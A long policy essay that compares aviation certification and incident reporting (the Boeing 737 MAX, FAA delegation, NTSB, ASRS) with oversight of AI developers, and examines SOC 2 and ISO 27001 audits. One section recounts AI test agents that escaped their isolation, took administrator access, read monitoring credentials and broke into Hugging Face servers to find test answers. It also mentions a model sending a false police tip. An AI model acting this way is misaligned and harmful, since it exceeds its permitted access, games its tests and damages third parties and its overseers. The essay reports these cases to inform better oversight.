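The best-known evidence is an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the more than 520 members of the ODA unit who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. Among those who perceived pressure, 80% had experienced it more than once. When Boeing's chief executive testified in 2019, he cited a different result from the survey, that 97% understood how to report pressure.

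Boeing and a consultancy it hired later asked similar questions:

| Survey | Who ran it | Responses | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The fall in reported interference in 2022 is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a different organisation asked the questions and the FAA had helped to write them. Fear of retaliation fell much less, and employees who fear it may be reluctant to report interference even in a survey. All three surveys measured perceptions, so none can show that pressure changed a particular decision about MCAS.

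Many FAA employees also felt pressure from industry. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so those with complaints may be overrepresented.

### An aircraft that complied with the rules

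The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in a February 2021 review (report AV2021020) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing model. FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying designs with overseeing delegates, and Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure that the delegates were independent.

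This finding is more worrying than rule-breaking would have been, because better enforcement alone would not have solved the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the regulatory system needed repair because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general still lists two as open, including the one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

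### Reforms since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the act requires the FAA to approve individual delegates and give them advisers from its own staff. It also forbids the FAA to delegate work on safety-critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will react, which is the issue the ten-second simulator test raised. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law, and by the end of 2021 it had missed the deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers.

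In September 2022, the FAA adopted a policy, not a regulation, against interference with delegates. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, companies must investigate every allegation of interference and report the results to the agency, and delegates may speak to FAA certification officials at any time. Boeing says that each of its delegates now has a named FAA contact. The FAA also renewed Boeing's authorisation that year for three years instead of the usual five.

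Changing the culture at Boeing has taken longer. According to AirInsight, an expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed some 4,000 pages of company documents, held more than 250 interviews, and in February 2024 described a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff over safety. The panel also found that managers could still retaliate through pay and ranking, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty handling allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing.

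The FAA had meanwhile also taken back the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It did this for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. From 29 September that year, it let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks.

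The FAA (2026) announced in July 2026 that eight months of data showed comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Since 20 July, Boeing has again issued them for all MAX and 787 aircraft. Regulators rarely test delegation this directly, but Boeing's staff presumably knew whose week it was, which weakens the comparison. It also covers only production, not design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect inspection of every finished MAX would have passed aircraft fitted with it.

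### Was delegation itself the mistake?

One reading of the case is that makers who certify their own work have a built-in conflict of interest, so only outsiders should certify or audit. Boeing paid the delegates, supervised them and controlled their careers while they judged its work. A whistleblower at the engine maker GE Aviation said he had to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted for the FAA. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, that expecting a company under financial pressure to always judge itself correctly "contradicts human nature".

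Defenders of delegation reply that it is normal worldwide and that safety has improved greatly while it has been in use. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over the two decades before the MAX crashes, although many things besides certification contributed. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* takes a middle position. Delegation is more likely to fail, it argues, when a company has reason to withhold information, the technology is hard to follow, the regulator lacks resources, and the company has political influence, and all four conditions were present in Boeing's case.

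The history of MCAS supports the second reading more than the first. Boeing's own delegates noticed the danger of relying on one sensor. The FAA official who approved the change to the manual worked outside Boeing but lacked the information to object. Independent review also fails if managers ignore the experts. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, senior FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. Making every delegate a government employee would not have solved these problems, and the FAA already struggles to compete with industry salaries.

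But the condition for delegation to work, a competent and fully informed regulator, is hard to meet. The FAA did not meet it despite having decades of experience and legal power over the product.

### AI developers' own safety tests

AI developers publish results from their own safety tests in the system cards that accompany new models. In most cases, no regulator has delegated this testing to them. A Boeing delegate applies rules that the FAA adopted, using authority that the FAA granted and can withdraw. An AI developer usually chooses its own tests, decides what counts as a pass, and selects which results to publish. The FAA took work back from Boeing, but most governments lack the powers and staff to take over AI testing. The European Union is a partial exception, since its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself.

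The defence of delegation in aviation does not carry over to AI developers' self-testing, because it relies on a capable regulator overseeing the delegates, and most AI models have no such regulator. A developer's wish to avoid a disaster is not an adequate substitute. Brookings notes an argument that aircraft makers have strong reasons to be careful, because crashes tend to happen soon and investigators can usually establish who was responsible. Yet the prospect of large losses did not prevent the MAX crashes, which, with the grounding, cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Harm from an AI model may be much harder to trace to its developer, which would make the developer's incentive weaker than Boeing's.

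Developers should keep testing their own models because, like Boeing's engineers, they have the best access and the earliest chance to find a fault. The lesson from Boeing that also applies to AI is that what insiders know must reach someone outside the company who can understand it and act on it. This is true whether a regulator, an independent auditor or the company runs the tests.

In practice, developers would have to disclose unfavourable results, even from tests that no rule requires, and report changes that make earlier results out of date. A company might test a model as a chatbot, later let it run programs on users' computers, and present the release as a minor update. An outside reviewer who saw only the original results would be in much the same position as the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

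Safety testers also need a way to reach an outside body without going through their managers. Giving each tester a named contact there, as Boeing's delegates now have, would take few resources. The contact would need technical knowledge and the power to delay a release, or at least influence over someone who has that power. The contact would be of little help at a regulator whose managers can dismiss the concerns of its own engineers.

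## Would aviation's incident reporting and accident investigation work for AI?

Boeing's delegates had worries about MCAS that never reached the FAA. Aviation has three systems for getting such information to people who can use it. Operators must report accidents and serious incidents, individuals can report mistakes and hazards confidentially, and an independent body investigates the worst cases without assigning blame. These systems supply much of the feedback on failures that keeps aviation's standards up to date.

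### Three systems, kept apart

American operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident, which means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. They must also report certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. The list is fairly specific, so an airline has little room to decide that an event doesn't count.

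Many close calls are not on the list. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington Dulles and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

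Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Analysts read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing, and keep no copy. They remove or generalize dates and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

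The FAA may not use incident reports sent to NASA to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities.

Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective and rules out assigning blame or liability. In the US, the NTSB investigates independently of the FAA, whose decisions it often has to examine. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The FAA must reply to its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. Manufacturers, airlines and unions contribute technical experts to an investigation, but may not send lawyers. People suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's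 final report as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators gathered.

Much of the evidence comes from two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for sound in the cockpit. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the cockpit recording itself, which makes it easier for pilots to accept being recorded at work.

### How much safer has reporting made flying?

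ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. Flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or one in almost 6 million flights.

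Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from reporting and investigation. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and flight simulators all improved during the same decades, and no comparable group of airlines went without accident investigation. The number of ASRS reports does not help either, because a rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report incidents.

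Individual cases are more informative. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1978 another airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing gear problem. The NTSB's investigation led to training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. In both cases, investigators found a cause that applied to other airlines, and the remedy spread well beyond the airline involved.

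The 737 MAX shows that the same systems can fail when reports omit important facts or the recipients act on them too slowly. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Their written report left out that step and some of the most alarming symptoms, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service. Investigators established MCAS's role soon after the crash, but regulators allowed the MAX to keep flying until a second one crashed.

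### What AI developers have to report

AI's oldest incident databases are voluntary and rely mainly on public sources. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had collected more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but it covers harm from AI systems already in use and leaves out near misses. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but notes that it is unclear how they use it. Unlike either arrangement, ASRS gets first-hand accounts from the people involved and publishes its findings.

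California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

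The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies must then send updates and a final report. These rules are closer to aviation's mandatory system, but they still focus on harm that has already happened.

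Proposals for a broader system predate this year's incidents. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent investigation agency. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats aviation and frontier AI as comparable and calls for mandatory reporting of incidents that occur after a model is deployed. The most serious incident of 2026 happened before deployment, so such a rule would not have covered it.

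### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards for the tests and tried to isolate the models from the internet. AI agents running on these models got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage.

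The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and others getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, then made repairs and resumed testing |
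| 10–13 July | Agents found a way into Hugging Face and extended their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI model |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert about its own systems and traced the attack to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |
| Late July | Hugging Face published a detailed report, to which OpenAI contributed |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR a separate investigation |

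Hugging Face found the attack first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it before the two companies made contact. For several days, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI had not noticed that its own model had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's first announcement, quoted in Willison's (2026) *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, described the model behind the attack as "still not known".

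Both companies investigated themselves. Hugging Face's account was 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its findings. OpenAI also worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on a study of the models' behaviour, which two METR employees and a Redwood contractor carried out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results.

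These investigations were fairly quick and in some respects candid. Within seven weeks of the attack, OpenAI had published the warnings it missed and evidence that its training may have reinforced the behaviour. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. An AI investigator would therefore need to publish a preliminary report within about 30 days, as aviation investigators do.

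An NTSB-style body would have added most by investigating what people at OpenAI knew and did. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although a team had seen an agent using it in May. It says it is still reviewing why. An NTSB-style body could have required staff to explain who knew what, why the June alert did not stop the test and whether deadlines influenced the decision. It could then have published the answers even if OpenAI objected. METR's team, by contrast, studied the agents and depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

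It could also have compared incidents across companies. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Similar failures at three developers suggest a problem with how the industry isolates its tests. An investigator with access to all three could find out whether the failures shared a cause and address its recommendations to every developer, including those that have not yet had an incident.

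Finally, a permanent investigator would have had a duty to act. California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities, but that European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By early September, experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

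The United States has no obvious agency for that job. The federal centre that assesses new AI models has no permanent leader, no longer publishes its research, and has staff who report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre may have useful expertise, but an investigator in that position would find it hard to criticise the government's decisions the way the NTSB regularly criticises the FAA's.

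### Can a report be both candid and safe to write?

The government inquiries that followed were mostly about legal responsibility. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming a lack of safeguards for the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

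Lawsuits give other companies a reason to disclose less in their incident reports. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor may learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission that is useful to other developers but presumably also helps California's lawyers make a case against the company. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed separating AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

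Nguyen and her co-authors warn of the opposite danger, that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than the environment the company designed or the decisions its managers made could give the company a defence. The word "rogue" does make a testing failure sound like an escape that nobody could have prevented.

Their criticism applies more to narrow investigations than to blameless ones. Indonesia's investigators did not assign blame for Lion Air 610, but they examined Boeing's design assumptions and the FAA's oversight as well as the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. Aviation leaves the search for culprits to a separate process. American prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the case.

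A safe harbour for AI should therefore protect the report, not the conduct it describes. The law might bar courts from using a developer's incident report against the developer but let them use the underlying logs, much as American courts distinguish between the NTSB's reports and the facts behind them. Protection from fines would be a larger concession. The FAA offers it to companies that promptly disclose their own violations, but requires them to fix the problem and checks that they have. Without a regulator able to make that check, an AI developer could escape a fine by reporting a violation and then leave the problem unfixed.

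### What would count as a near miss?

People can't count or compare incidents without a shared definition. Aviation often has a simple one. For example, the FAA treats two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other as a near mid-air collision, and accepts a pilot's report of a collision hazard at greater distances. As of July 2025, AI had no agreed definition even of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That study's working definition covers events that caused harm and events that could have.

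In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

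These definitions are a real improvement. Under them, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May would probably have counted as a control incident by itself, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to the developer's judgment. An agent might try a forbidden action thousands of times during training, and requiring a separate report for each attempt would make the important ones hard to find. Developers could report the total number of such attempts and write full reports only when an agent got past a control.

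The definition also excludes actions that an attacker directs. This makes sense for studying loss of control, but it leaves out most misuse. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails has reason to hide it, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Even developers may notice harm late. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September.

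Medicine is a better model than aviation for harm from AI misuse. Doctors report suspected side effects without having to prove what caused them, and regulators look for patterns across many reports. Banks, police forces and AI developers could pool reports of suspected misuse in a similar way. Much misuse would still go unreported, so a low count could not show that a model was safe.

### A flight recorder for AI

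In some ways, AI incidents are easier to reconstruct than air crashes. Developers can record every instruction a model received and every action it took, and can often read the reasoning it wrote down. That reasoning is useful but, like a pilot's conversation, may not reveal everything behind a decision. Investigators can also rerun a preserved copy of the model under similar conditions, which is impossible with a wrecked aircraft. This remains possible for the research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

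AI lacks a rule about what to record, how long to keep it, and who may read it. GovAI recommends specifying the data that developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Hugging Face went several days without knowing whose model had attacked it, which better tracing might have prevented.

The record also has to be out of the model's reach. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An agent with that much access might be able to alter or delete ordinary logs. AI's equivalent of a crash-proof box would be a separate system that lets the agent's environment add entries but not edit them. Such a recorder is feasible for models that run on a developer's own computers. It wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download,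 because users could leave it out. Recording ordinary customers' conversations would also raise privacy problems that a flight data recorder doesn't.

### Who could report in confidence?

An AI developer could not expect the anonymity that ASRS gives a pilot. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. For example, readers would have recognized the developer from a description of an unreleased model that attacked another firm in July.

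But ASRS protects people, not manufacturers. Its public reports usually name the type of aircraft, and large airliners come from very few makers. An AI version could likewise name the model and conceal the employee. This would protect employees who report a problem that hundreds of people might have seen, such as pressure to shorten safety tests, but managers could easily guess who reported an experiment that only five people knew about. Those employees would need legal protection from retaliation as well as confidentiality. SB 53 already gives some protection to employees who work on the most serious risks.

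Reports could also come from outside the developer. Hospitals, banks and software firms see how models behave in daily use, and there are enough of them that a report would be hard to trace. Outside researchers already report security flaws. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, although it was neither a customer testing the product nor a researcher looking for flaws, which is a good argument for accepting reports from anyone affected. SB 53 requires California to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, though the law's narrow definition of those incidents limits what people can usefully report.

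An AI reporting system could start with these groups, without waiting for an investigation agency. Reports should go to a body that neither regulates developers nor depends on them for money or access. NASA fills this role for pilots. The body would need staff who can tell a serious flaw from an ordinary mistake, and a way to warn every developer quickly. Companies that use AI models would also need to know which version they were running when something went wrong, and developers do not always tell them.

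## Do security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 suit AI developers?

Before a bank sends its customers' data to a software company, it wants some assurance, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Business customers now also ask AI developers for these documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have obtained both. The documents cover the company and its computers, so they can help answer questions such as who can copy a model's weights, but they were not designed to show whether the model itself is safe.

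### How each document comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A company's management describes its system and the controls that protect it, and signs a statement that the description is fair. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls against AICPA's Trust Services Criteria and gives an opinion. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* lists the criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a company can leave out privacy and still have a SOC 2 report.

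The criteria are broad. For example, one requires a company to restrict access to its systems but doesn't specify how. AICPA adds "points of focus", which suggest what a good control might cover, but a company doesn't have to address them all. As Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains, the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Two companies with clean reports may therefore protect their data quite differently.

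In a SOC 2 Type I examination, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The Type II report lists each control, how the auditor tested it, and any exceptions. An auditor may find several exceptions and still give a clean opinion, so customers who read only the opinion miss the most useful part of the report. Both types of examination produce an attestation and have no pass mark, although people often call companies "SOC 2 certified".

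An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's system for managing information security. The company must identify the risks to its information, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities, check its own work and correct any problems it finds. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. A certification body reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. Customers usually see the certificate and a short statement of its scope, but not the auditor's findings.

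An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification body's files, watches its auditors at work and can withdraw its accreditation. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under an international agreement, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone. In most countries, unaccredited firms can also legally sell ISO 27001 certificates, and a buyer who doesn't look for the accreditation mark may not notice the difference.

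Common Criteria evaluations cover products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions, and a licensed laboratory examines the product against it. The assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thorough the examination was. At level 1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described, while at level 7 the manufacturer must also supply a formal, mathematical verification of the design.

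A product can achieve a high level against modest requirements. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 achieved level 4 against requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. That assumption no longer held once someone connected it to the internet.

A security target would suit a general-purpose AI model poorly because nobody can list everything the model should and shouldn't do, which also makes it hard to certify like an aircraft. But the scheme could work well for equipment that protects a model. For example, a hardware module that stores the encryption keys for the weights has a narrow job, and a laboratory can test whether an attacker can extract the keys.

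### Who may copy the weights?

In a hypothetical SOC 2 Type II examination, a developer's management describes four controls that protect a model's weights. Staff need a security manager's approval before they can copy the weights. The company removes their access within a day after they leave. The manager reviews the list of authorised people every quarter. A system logs each copy and alerts the security team to unusual ones. The examination covers January to June.

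The auditor first asks staff how each control works and watches them carry it out. The auditor then gets a list of everyone who received access during the period, preferably straight from the system, because an edited list would make the test unreliable. If the list has 60 entries, the auditor might pick 25 and, for each one, look for an approval dated before the access began.

Some of the detail comes from the points of focus. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 version covers cutting off remote employees' access as soon as they leave, and separating duties so that nobody approves or tests their own changes. An auditor might likewise check that no manager had approved their own access to the model weights.

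| Control | What the auditor examines | What the auditor does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before access | 25 of the 60 approvals | Whether the other 35 people had approval |
| Removal within a day of leaving | Departure dates and account closures for a sample of leavers | Whether a leaver had already taken a copy |
| Quarterly review | Records of both reviews | How carefully the manager read the list |
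| Logs and alerts | The system's settings and the response to a sample of alerts | Whether a skilled thief could avoid setting off an alert |

A sample of 25 is good at detecting bad habits. If five of the 60 people had no approval, the chance that all five would fall among the 35 the auditor didn't check is

(35/60) × (34/59) × (33/58) × (32/57) × (31/56) ≈ 0.06

so the auditor would find at least one of them 94% of the time. But if only one person had no approval, the chance of missing that person would be 35/60, or 58%. Most companies can live with a rare lapse in paperwork. With weights, one unauthorised copy may be enough to lose the model for good. Checking all 60 approvals would take perhaps a day or two longer, and it seems well worth paying for.

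A larger gap comes from letting management choose the scope. Companies commission SOC 2 reports for their customers, so the reports naturally focus on customers' data rather than the developer's own model weights. Management might include the servers that run its released models but leave out the research computers, where the newest and most capable models are. Such a report would not cover the systems that run models like the unreleased one behind most of the damage to Hugging Face.

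The list of 60 people may also omit AI agents, which older companies did not have to account for. Agents now do much of the work at frontier developers, often using credentials that belong to staff or automated services. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. An auditor would need a list of every account that can read the weights, whether or not a person uses it.

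Finally, the auditor in this example never tries to steal anything. Penetration testers do, and a company can offer their results as evidence, but the Trust Services Criteria do not specify how capable a thief the defences should stop. RAND, an American research institute, proposed a more suitable scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five levels run from defences that should stop amateurs to defences that might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. An auditor who used such a scale could tell a government how capable an attacker the company's defences should stop. Governments badly need this information, and an ordinary SOC 2 opinion leaves it out.

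### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones is a misleading way to judge whether certification improves security, because companies choose whether to apply. Careful companies may apply because they find certification easy, while careless ones may want the certificate more. Breaches are also hard to count, since a company with good monitoring will discover intrusions that others would miss.

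Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson addressed part of this problem in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). They studied American hospitals that had declared to the government that they met its standards for electronic health records, which included analysing security risks. They matched these hospitals with similar ones that had made no declaration, and compared changes in the number of breaches. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later. The study found no link between making the declaration and malicious breaches by insiders.

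The last result is a reason to doubt that paperwork will stop an employee from selling a model's weights. However, the study is only indirect evidence about SOC 2 or ISO 27001, because the hospitals attested to their own compliance and the government paid them for meeting the standards. An outside auditor might have had more effect or caught hospitals that exaggerated.

In research published in 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe against independent safety ratings. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Presumably the seal attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. Those sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and the requirements were too lax to keep them out.

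The figures are more encouraging for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five basic requirements, including firewalls, prompt software updates and protection against malware. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that gap must be due to the kind of organisation that joins, but the gap is very large, and the requirements plausibly contribute to it because they are specific and block common attacks. This is a reason to write requirements for AI developers in similar detail, though it doesn't show that the same controls would stop a foreign intelligence service.

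Researchers at Masaryk University matched Common Criteria certificates, which cover products, with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities and found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is also a correlation, but it could help the people who write security targets decide which requirements to keep.

Researchers from the same university also discovered the best-known failure of a certified product. In 2017 they and their colleagues announced that a software library in chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Someone with the public half of a key could calculate the private half for between a few cents and tens of thousands of dollars, depending on the key's length. Products with the flaw had Common Criteria certificates at level 5 with additional requirements, and had been on sale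 since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

The laboratories had privileged access to the product, while the researchers who found the flaw started from the keys it produced. AI auditors will face the same situation. Documents and interviews can show how a developer meant a safeguard to work, but someone also has to study its outputs, and outsiders without privileged access may notice what the official examiners missed.

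### The Delve allegations

An honest auditor can overlook a flaw, but a more basic worry is whether the audit took place at all. In March 2026, an anonymous client raised this worry about Delve, an American startup whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Delve promised to use AI to do in days what normally takes months, and was worth $300 million according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

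The client, writing as deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, alleged that the company had drafted auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that the audit firms merely signed them. If true, this would undermine the audits, because SOC 2 auditors must be independent and form their own conclusions. The client also accused Delve of supplying minutes for board meetings that never happened, and of letting clients publish a page of security measures before they had done any work.

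Delve has disputed the claims and, according to Inc., attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. It has also blamed jealous competitors, according to deepdelver.

The most widely repeated figure in the case is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were allegedly nearly identical. It appears in *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, a Hacker News discussion in which one user quotes a summary of the allegations from another forum. The summary's figure of 99.8% is the share of reports that contained the same text, not a measure of how closely their wording matched.

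Shared text proves little on its own, since accounting standards prescribe much of the wording of an auditor's opinion. It would be far more serious if reports on companies with different systems listed the same risks, samples and test results. To establish that, someone would have to compare the reports with the auditors' working papers rather than rely on a forum post.

Several clients, including the AI companies Wispr Flow and Lovable, announced that they were moving to other providers. Around 3 April, the startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and asked the founders to leave its programme, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, a firm in the same business as Delve. By then Delve also faced a separate accusation of passing off another startup's open-source software as its own, so Y Combinator's decision is weak evidence about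 the audit reports.

AICPA has responded in more general terms. In a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor, quoted in Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, it promised to take action against its members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or stayed out of peer review, in which accountants inspect each other's firms. In May 2026 it issued an alert to peer reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not name Delve, explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly quick audit, may need to compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical and take no account of the client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change how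 it manages quality.

The AICPA also planned to start contacting reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients in June. These are sensible precautions against a known risk, but none of them is a finding that Delve or its auditors falsified anything.

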